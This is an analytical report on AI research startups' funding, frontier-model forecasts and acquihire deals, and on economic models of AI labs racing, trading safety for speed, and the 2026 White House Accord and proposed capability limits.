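Text diffusion models write a whole block of text at once and improve it over several passes, which can be much faster than writing one word at a time. Energy-based models score complete answers against a set of rules and search for the one that fits best. Supporters think this suits problems where an answer must be provably correct.

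The large labs were already familiar with most of these ideas, and several began there. LeCun developed JEPA while he was at Meta, and Silver did his best-known work at DeepMind. The startups differ from the large labs mainly in how far they commit to an idea. Google DeepMind can study world models while it puts most of its effort into Gemini, but AMI has nothing else to rely on. Ineffable wants to do without human data, whereas the large labs usually apply reinforcement learning to a model already trained on text from much of the internet.

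The claim that labs neglect certain research directions is strongest for energy-based models and for attempts to learn from much less data. Ben Spector, a Stanford doctoral student on leave, is trying to do the latter at Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January 2026 with no product planned. The claim is weaker for open weights. Fortune notes that Meta, once a leader in open models, has moved towards closed ones, so American labs neglect open weights somewhat, but Chinese labs don't.

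Investors have also put more money into the less unusual ideas. The six startups have raised about $17 billion. Ineffable and AMI, which reject the large labs' approach most clearly, received $2.1 billion of it, or about an eighth. Thinking Machines and Reflection, which build language models much like everyone else's, received more than three times as much. Safe Superintelligence raised nearly half of the total, and outsiders can't tell how new its methods are.

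A startup can still matter if it continues research that a large company has cut back, as Meta did at LeCun's former laboratory. But some of the people it hires would otherwise have done unusual research at a university. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who founded Inception, told the Wall Street Journal's Kate Clark that more people were leaving academia than at any time in his ten years there. Low (2026) reposted her report in *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*.

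### When FutureSearch expects a frontier model

FutureSearch asked when each of the six startups would first have a frontier model. To qualify, a startup that releases its models has to reach the top five on a recognised index of model capability. One that keeps its models private can qualify if credible reporting and independent experts establish that its model is equally good.

In the table, the median is the date by which FutureSearch thinks the startup has an even chance of succeeding. The range leaves out roughly the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of outcomes.

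| Startup | Median date | Range | Compute at the end of 2028, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 290 megawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 120 megawatts |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 900 megawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 160 megawatts |
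| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 210 megawatts |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 28 megawatts |

These dates are much less precise than they look. In August, FutureSearch put Safe Superintelligence's median in early 2029, but June 2030 still appears in its separate forecast for the company. Thinking Machines' median appears as both June 2030 and January 2032. Forecasts that move by two years within a few months are weak evidence that one startup is six months ahead of another. The gap between the first three startups and the last three is more informative.

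The top-five rule is also stricter than it sounds, because an index can list the same model several times with different settings. When FutureSearch made its August forecast, versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held all five top places, so Google DeepMind would have failed too.

**Example: the chance that at least one startup succeeds**

According to the forecasts, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines each have at least about a 10 percent chance of having a frontier model by July 2028. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 27 percent or more, because the probability that all three fail would be at most 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent.

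The true figure is probably lower, because the three startups could easily fail together.

### Is backing a startup a bet against early superintelligence?

FutureSearch concludes from its forecasts that anyone who invests in a research startup must expect language models to stop improving and AI to take at least ten years to transform the world. It expects superhuman AI around 2031, about when the first startups might catch up with today's kind of frontier. The argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The lab with the best models and the most compute would then improve fastest and extend its lead, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have both.

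Many startup founders expect something like this. The Journal reported in January 2026 that a large group of leading researchers thought models such as ChatGPT and Claude had hit a dead end, but the large labs disputed this. Those models have kept improving quickly since, so the claim now looks weaker.

FutureSearch has its own position to defend, since it helped write the timeline forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its forecaster says that he believes in language models and LeCun doesn't, and that this may explain why AMI came last.

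Even if FutureSearch's dates are right, investors can still profit from a company that never reaches the frontier. FutureSearch calls Thinking Machines the startup most likely to become a great business without a frontier model, and predicts it will have annualised revenue of $460 million at the end of 2027, with a range of $140 million to $1.4 billion. Early investors can also gain from a rise in valuation alone. Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in seven months.

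A large lab might also pay for a startup's results before they lead to a frontier model. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, when the startup had only its staff and their ideas to offer. Such deals become more likely if large labs get richer, as they probably would if AI progressed rapidly.

Text-based rankings also can't measure everything these companies build. A world model that helped robots handle unfamiliar objects might be very valuable and never appear on Artificial Analysis's index. FutureSearch accepts this point, and in a second forecast about AMI's field it gives a 21 percent chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028.

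The probabilities also matter. An investor can think that early superintelligence is likely and still back a startup.

**Example: buying a stake that will probably fail**

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the large labs' methods lead quickly to superintelligence and make a startup's shares worthless. In the other 25 percent, those methods stall, and the startup has a one-in-five chance of returning 60 times the investment. The expected return is three times the investment (0.25 × 0.2 × 60), even though the investor thinks the startup has only a 5 percent chance of success.

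Many venture funds also own shares in large labs. For them, a startup is more like insurance, because it may pay off in just the cases where their OpenAI or Anthropic shares do badly. FutureSearch is right that a startup can reach the frontier only in a fairly narrow set of futures, but it goes too far in concluding that investors don't believe in recursive self-improvement.

### Raising more money: the case of Thinking Machines

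A startup that is looking for new investors can lose its staff in the meantime.

Thinking Machines began in February 2025 with six founders, all from OpenAI. That summer, Meta tried to hire more than a dozen of its researchers. Meta reportedly offered one founder, Andrew Tulloch, $1.5 billion over several years, equal to three-quarters of what the startup had raised. He refused at first but left for Meta in October.

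In November, Bloomberg reported that Thinking Machines was discussing a funding round that would value it at about $50 billion, four times its July valuation. Its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and two colleagues were unhappy with the company's direction. According to Contrary Research, they asked Murati to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions, while she was dissatisfied with his work. On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that she had replaced him. Less than an hour later, OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, his co-founder Luke Metz and the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Some accounts list three departing founders, but Contrary Research and the Journal name only Zoph and Metz.

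The funding talks collapsed afterwards, according to an AIwire report cited in FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation*. The timing suggests that the departures did serious damage, which makes sense when investors are paying mainly for a team. But the startup had no foundation model and little revenue at the time, so $50 billion may have been too much anyway.

Thinking Machines was seeking $5 billion to $6 billion in September, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*. Nvidia would supply about half of the round. Business Insider reported in early November that the round was closing, but no one had reported its completion by 25 November.

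Prices for the same company differed greatly within weeks. In August, investors trading existing shares valued Thinking Machines at about $13.5 billion, which would have given the first investors a gain of about 12 percent. At $40 billion, they would have more than tripled their money, before dilution from any shares issued in between. Neither figure reliably measures the company's worth, because trades in existing shares can be small and the shares may carry fewer rights, while Nvidia can expect sales in return for its money.

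### Becoming an ordinary business

A startup can also fund itself through sales. Cohere, founded in 2019 by former Google researchers, chose early to sell models to businesses instead of competing with ChatGPT for consumers. Thinking Machines has a similar option with Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models.

Thinking Machines' revenue alone doesn't yet justify its price. A $40 billion valuation is 160 to 270 times its estimated annualised revenue, compared with about 22 times for Anthropic at its IPO. Investors who pay this much must expect very fast growth, a much better model or an acquisition.

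The large companies can offer the same service. OpenAI publishes models that customers can adapt, and Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds let customers fine-tune models on their own data. Because Inkling is free, other companies can also run it for customers and keep most of the profit. Thinking Machines gets a share from some of these companies, but FutureSearch expects that share to be smaller than what a closed lab earns from its own service.

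### Selling the company, or only its people

Radical Ventures describes three futures for a research startup. At best it joins the frontier, at worst it runs out of money, and in the middle case a larger company absorbs its staff and technology. The firm therefore treats absorption as the ordinary result, even though, as an investor, it has good reason to sound optimistic.

Sometimes a buyer acquires the whole company. In 2023, Databricks bought MosaicML, a two-year-old startup that made software for training models, for $1.3 billion. In such a sale, employees usually receive cash or shares in the buyer in exchange for their own shares.

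Since 2024, large companies have often hired a startup's founders and best researchers and paid for a licence to its technology, without buying the company itself. The payments and staff numbers below come from press reports.

| Deal | Payment | Who moved | What happened to the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most of 70 staff | Turned to selling AI to businesses |
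| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 others | Kept its chatbot service; bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Two founders and about 40 others | Cognition, a rival, bought it within days |

A large company can hire a rival's team faster than it can buy the rival outright, because competition authorities may take months to approve a purchase. Authorities can still review these hiring deals. In 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, though it then cleared the deal.

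The arrangement can be risky for everyone who isn't hired. Standard American venture contracts entitle preferred shareholders to their money if the company is sold or grants an exclusive licence to nearly all its technology. These deals used non-exclusive licences, so investors may have to negotiate for a payment they would have received automatically in a sale.

**Example: who gets paid**

Suppose a large company spends $1 billion to hire a startup's best people and license its technology. It promises $400 million to the 30 people it hires and pays $600 million to the startup, which has 100 other employees and has raised $500 million from investors. If the startup repays the investors, $100 million remains for the other employees and for the business they now have to run without its founders. If the large company had promised $600 million to the people it hired, the startup would have received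 only $400 million, which isn't enough to repay the investors in full.

In practice, investors have often done well. Google's money reportedly bought out Character.AI's investors at about two and a half times what they had paid in its last round. Staff can lose out, though. At Windsurf, many of the remaining employees expected little from the deal until Cognition agreed to include them in its own.

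A large company will usually hire a famous researcher whatever happens to their startup, which gives founders an option that their investors and employees lack. Investors have noticed this, and Dave Munichiello of GV, Alphabet's venture firm and a backer of Flapping Airplanes, told the Journal he wants to know whether founders are "in it for 10 years".

### Bankruptcy

Character.AI let users talk to invented characters and was once worth more than $1 billion. After the Google deal, it kept its service but lost the founders who had built its models. It also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The company announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

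A bankrupt AI company's most valuable remaining asset may be its users' data. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI's chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. User data will move with the service, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

The winning bid was little more than 1 percent of what Google had reportedly paid two years earlier. The price fell partly because of the lawsuits and the company's troubles, and partly because the researchers had already left. The bankruptcy probably hurt the remaining shareholders and creditors most, since the venture funds had already been bought out with Google's money.

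### How people and ideas return to large companies

Most of these startups' founders come from large companies. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 from DeepMind, more than from the other three leading labs combined. Many later return to large companies. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 and returned in 2024, and Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded both DeepMind and Inflection, went to run Microsoft's consumer AI business.

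Founders can leave for larger companies even while their startup is healthy. Daniel Gross, the co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta after Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in July 2026, the month Inkling came out. Of Thinking Machines' six founders, only Murati and John Schulman remain.

The large company gets researchers who have spent a year or more on an idea with someone else's money and who know which experiments failed, information that published papers rarely include. A licence adds the right to use the startup's code and models. Without a licence, confidentiality agreements limit what the researchers can take with them, but they still remember which methods looked promising.

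Ideas can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Thinking Machines has published research on when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, and its rivals can download Inkling. AMI's papers are public as well. Safe Superintelligence has published nothing, so a large company that wants its methods would have to hire its staff, license its technology or buy the company.

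## Whether more money and more rivals speed up development

Investment in an AI lab speeds up the whole field only if it leads to more chips, electricity or research than there would otherwise be. If the lab uses the money to outbid another lab for the same chips, it speeds up its own work but slows the other lab's. Competition could still speed up development in that case, because a lab that fears its rivals may put more of its compute into research.

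### What money buys during a shortage

The high prices that Google and Anthropic paid for extra chips in 2026 suggest that labs were bidding for a limited supply of compute. More money can't end such a shortage quickly, because chip factories, data centres and grid connections take years to build.

**Example: 50 percent more money, 10 percent more chips**

Suppose, using invented figures, that all labs together spend $100 billion a year on chips that rent for $2.00 an hour. The next year their budgets grow by half, but suppliers can provide only 10 percent more chips. The price rises to about $2.73 an hour (2.00 × 1.5 ÷ 1.1). Of the extra $50 billion, $10 billion pays for new capacity at the old price, and $40 billion goes to the chips' owners through higher prices.

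Research speed grows more slowly than the number of chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace. On that assumption, 10 percent more compute makes research about 5 percent faster.

The speed of development also depends on who gets the chips. If a newly funded startup outbids a large lab for a tenth of the lab's research compute, the lab slows by about 5 percent, and the startup may be too far behind to make up for the lost progress. Funding a startup could therefore slow progress at the frontier slightly for a while. Progress can also speed up if a company that rents out chips, such as SpaceX, moves a startup's chips to a large lab.

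Over several years, more money increases the supply of computing power. Cloud companies build data centres because labs have signed long contracts for them. The money labs raised in 2026 probably did little to increase the total amount of AI research that year, but it will do more by 2028. Most of this effect comes from the large labs, because few startups can sign a ten-year contract.

### Why rivals might cut safety to win

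Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known argument about AI races in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

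Each team gets 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if it wins safely, and 1 minus the "enmity" if a rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the two best teams know each other's capabilities. The weaker team can win by choosing a safety level that is lower than the leader's by slightly more than the leader's advantage in capability. It will do so if a riskier victory is worth more to it than a safer defeat. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety until its rival no longer gains by undercutting it:

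leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

**Example: a narrow lead**

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If losing safely is worth half as much as winning safely, enmity is 0.5. With the same lead, the leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

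Adding teams narrows the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second best by an average of 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Although no team wants a disaster, at an enmity of 1 the average chance of one rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five.

Less enmity between labs would help, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar model to study a promise by labs to share extremely large profits. Common ownership could have the same effect in theory, but the large labs' shared investors probably own too little of them.

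The argument assumes that spending on safety speeds up a lab less than its other spending does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) states this assumption explicitly, while allowing that safety spending may still add some speed. The assumption seems likely to hold for tests that delay a release, but it is less clear for work that makes a coding agent follow instructions reliably, because the lab's own engineers use the agent and customers will pay for it.

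### How much faster labs might go

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model covers who wins the race but not when. Gan adds timing by having each lab choose what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the remainder is used to serve customers. The race covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

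At a research share of 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months. For any other share, the arrival formula with Gan's numbers filled in is:

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + √(50 ÷ x) × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1)

T is the number of months until the end of the period, and x is the research share in percent. The 12 appears because a lab's research capacity doubles every 12 months if it keeps the same share.

**Example: halving the research share**

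At a share of 25 percent, √(50 ÷ 25) is 1.414, and 2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1 is 1.828. Multiplying them and adding 1 gives 3.586, which is 2 to the power of 1.842. T is therefore 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months.

Halving the share delays arrival by only about four months, because a lab with half the compute still moves at 71 percent of the pace and its stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. It therefore reaches the later stages with more chips than a faster lab would have had at the same point.

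#### What a lab gains and what it risks

Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, so with Gan's numbers it usually reduces the danger. A lab compares this benefit with what it loses by arriving later. Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over the period; a total of 1.39, for example, corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least:

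N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects a preference for earning money sooner. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market. The prize share, π, is the winner's prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to earn.

**Example: three labs**

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent a month and π at one half. The discounting part is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 percent, and the contest part is 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

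The discount rate counts three times because a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' earnings, while each lab considers only its own losses. The contest part disappears under a common rule because one of the labs wins the prize no matter what speed they all choose.

| Scenario | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
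| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe assumed scenarios. The three labs, the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would pick a share of 50 percent. The model therefore calculates the 69 months from an assumed 18 months.

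If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule allows a research share of 0.72 percent. The period would then last about 48 months by the arrival formula. The direction of the result stays the same, but the size of the delay depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three labs settle on a research share of 50 percent.

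A research share of 0.06 percent would almost stop capability research. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' expected earnings at the end of the period. It leaves out their sales before then, the benefits of better AI to everyone else and the harm a catastrophe would do to the public, so 69 months is not necessarily the ideal delay.

Investors could affect speed through the contest part. If the winner's prize were a quarter of the labs' possible earnings instead of half, racing labs would choose a research share of about 8 percent and take around 29 months. Investors who expect one lab to capture most of the market therefore give every lab more reason to hurry than investors who expect several to prosper.

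### When one more startup matters

The racing labs in Gan's analysis start at the same point and have equal compute, so going from three labs to four doesn't represent the launch of a typical research startup.

**Example: a startup two years behind**

In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A startup that trails three evenly matched large labs by 24 months has a 5 percent chance of winning the prize. Its entry lowers each large lab's chance from 33.3 to 31.6 percent and hardly changes how much each gains by speeding up.

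In FutureSearch's median forecasts, even the most promising startups are several years from a frontier model, so for now another startup probably puts little extra pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic. A startup would matter more if it caught up, or if it found a method that let it skip ahead. It could also speed up frontier development without catching up, if a large lab copied that method or hired the people who invented it.

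A fourth lab at the frontier would be more serious, but whether it would make the others go faster depends on whether each lab adds its own danger. In the table, the total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are, so each of four labs is responsible for less of it than each of three. If each lab adds its own danger instead, a fourth lab lowers the hurdle for accepting a month's delay from 8.3 to about 8.0 percent. The labs slow down slightly, but the total risk still rises because a catastrophe could start at any of four labs instead of three. Gan finds the same increase in total risk for every number of labs up to five.

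A startup with a weaker model would add less danger than this, since the hazard in the model grows with capability.

### Full publication and real open-weight releases

Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so speeding up would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so a lab that added to the danger would bear the full effect on its own earnings. With both reasons for racing gone, the labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

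An open-weight release falls well short of this. It gives rivals a finished model but usually not the training data, the failed experiments or the research for the next one. Labs also release a model some time after training it. If everyone else learned of a lab's work six months late, the lab could keep a six-month head start, which would multiply its odds of beating each rival by almost 1.6. The leading labs also publish the least, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed.

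Partial openness could even make a race closer. If open releases help followers more than leaders, as Kimi K2.5 helped Thinking Machines, they shrink the lead that would have let a leader be careful. Gan notes that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Investors also probably wouldn't pay for full publication. In Gan's model some lab still wins the prize, as if by lottery, but in a real market labs with identical technology would probably compete on price until there was much less to win.

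### Splitting the same money among more labs

Many new labs would have to compete with existing ones for the same chips and researchers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the industry reaches AGI sooner but with a higher chance of disaster.

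This result is about how firms use resources, whereas Gan assumes that each added lab has its own compute. In both analyses, more frontier labs mean more risk. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors have the stronger result on speed, because a fourth lab can slow the others under Gan's alternative assumption about danger.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving existing firms more money always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and more money can make the result safer because firms can pursue both speed and caution. Above that number, more money makes the result more dangerous. An investor who gives $5 billion to an existing lab could therefore reduce the risk if there are few labs, but could increase it by using the same money to create another competitor.

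When there are more firms than the critical number, they keep racing even though they expect they would be better off if nobody built AGI. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could help explain why AI executives warn about the technology while raising money to build it, though they might also warn for publicity or because they think they can build it more safely.

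### Why labs might hold back without a law

Rival firms that share a danger don't always race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, but above that level a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

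In the simplest version, the risk is the same however far the leader has gone past the safe level. Two cutoffs then determine what the firms do:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how quickly a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how quickly that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. If the risk is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between the cutoffs, they may either race or both keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above the upper cutoff, keeping to the safe pace is worthwhile, but racing at all times no longer is.

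**Example: faster safety research**

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. A risk level of 0.3 is below both, so the firms race. If safety advances at 90 percent of their top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The same risk level is now above both, so the firms keep to the safe pace.

When safety work progresses faster, a firm gives up less growth by waiting. Public promises also have some value in the middle range, because a lab that believes its rival will hold back may do best by holding back too.

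To sustain a joint slowdown, firms have to be able to see cheating. Labs use some models internally before releasing them, which could let one build up a lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is moderate, a joint slowdown survives only if the delay between internal use and release is short enough. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, by contrast, that teams could become more dangerous as they learned more about each other's capabilities. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so knowing that a rival is close encourages it to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so they can respond when they see a rival speed up. Repeated choice seems closer to how labs behave, since they release several models a year.

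In this model, a leader that slows down also lets its rival catch up. Investors in the leading lab would lose an advantage they had paid for, while investors in a rival startup would benefit, so the two groups may disagree about how fast development should go even if they agree about the danger.

### What people chose in an experiment

All these models assume that labs calculate their interests well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by pairing participants in a simple race. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved forward one step, or chose Unsafe and moved one and a half steps for a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize.

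Unsafe choices added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models played the same kind of race, states that a setback wiped out everything the player had earned, including the prize. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

**Example: a few unsafe rounds**

A player in the 60 percent group chooses Unsafe in three of nine rounds. The player's risk of a setback is 60 × 3 ÷ 9, or 20 percent. The player moves 10.5 steps, compared with 9 for a rival who always chooses Safe.

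People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, and that those who disliked risk would also choose it less often.

A further analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs. The strongest influence was the opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it rose by more than 80 percent, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

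The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead didn't have the same effect. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them.

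Each player alone bore the risk of their choices, whereas a lab's risks also fall on everyone else. Many players still chose the faster option, which suggests that people copy a rival's risk-taking even without the shared danger in Gan's model. But the game was short and played between strangers, while a lab's decisions involve boards, lawyers and months of discussion.

### The White House Accord

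In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

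The agreement that followed was much weaker. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

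The accord had no deadlines until December. By the end of that month, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the promises remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

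The accord does not limit speed or penalise a company that breaks its promises. In Gan's model, each lab therefore gains as much as before by arriving first, and the race is unchanged. Audits could lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would also raise their research share to 75 percent and reach the end of the period in about 16 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited research.

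Gan's model can't show whether the audits will be any good, and it leaves out delays that a strict auditor might cause. But the labs' behaviour so far fits the prediction that they won't slow down. On the day OpenAI signed, it announced products meant to make AI more independent.

#### A lab that slows down alone

A pledge that only one lab keeps would achieve little. If one of Gan's three labs cut its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and finish about two months later. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that a firm's credible promise to slow down would lead its rivals to do the same. Gan shows that this depends on the size of the prize, and that rivals could speed up when the prize is small.

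### Limits on capability

OpenAI proposed a different kind of agreement on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. These limits resemble the safe level in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Unlike the accord, they could reduce the reward for racing, because a lab that reached the limit early would have to wait there.

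OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower scores are better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to manipulate, and he expects that a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That objection looks strong, because many recent gains have come from training after a model has learned to predict text. A lab could stay within the limit while its models became much better at writing software or doing research. A limit based on several capability tests would be harder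 to evade, though labs would have to agree on the tests and keep them secret.

Critics argue that government limits could protect the leading companies, but this depends on the kind of limit. If each lab may spend only a small share of its compute on research, the lab with the most compute stays ahead and a startup can hardly catch up. A ceiling on capability stops only the leaders, so followers can close the gap. Startups' investors should therefore prefer a ceiling, as long as startups can afford to prove their models safe.

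### Competition law and foreign rivals

US antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. A joint pause in training could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose were safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the possible antitrust problems, including limiting output, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive business information. Labs that fear an investigation might avoid useful cooperation, even if a court would eventually have approved it. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

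Some cooperation is easier to defend under antitrust law. US authorities weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, instead of treating the agreement as automatically illegal, when a research venture or technical standard qualifies under a law on cooperative research. Shared safety tests and accident reports are closer to this kind of cooperation than a promise to delay the next model. Even so, Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's view that the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

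A law requiring every lab to slow down would avoid much of this difficulty, because the labs would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal. It would also bind labs that would have refused to join a deal. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may support such rules out of self-interest, since a limit on everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

A US law still wouldn't bind Chinese labs. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and many American opponents of a slowdown fear that it would let China take the lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American rush could push China into one. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and with other countries. The chip restrictions on Chinese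 labs may give American labs some room to slow down, but probably not the four extra years that Gan's common rule would take.

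## Who can overrule whom: votes, boards and release decisions

Without a law that makes every lab slow down, each company mostly decides for itself whether to release a finished model. Investors have paid for much of that model and lose money if it isn't released. Their influence over the decision depends on their legal rights and on how soon the company will need more money from them.

### How an investor can influence a lab

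| Means of influence | Does it need a legal right? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Yes, attached to the shares | Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic |
| Board seat | Yes, in the company's charter or a contract | Investors elected one of Anthropic's seven directors before its IPO |
| Veto | Yes, in the charter or a contract | An investor blocks a sale of the company |
| Staged payment | Yes, in the funding contract | Amazon will release $35 billion to OpenAI after an IPO |
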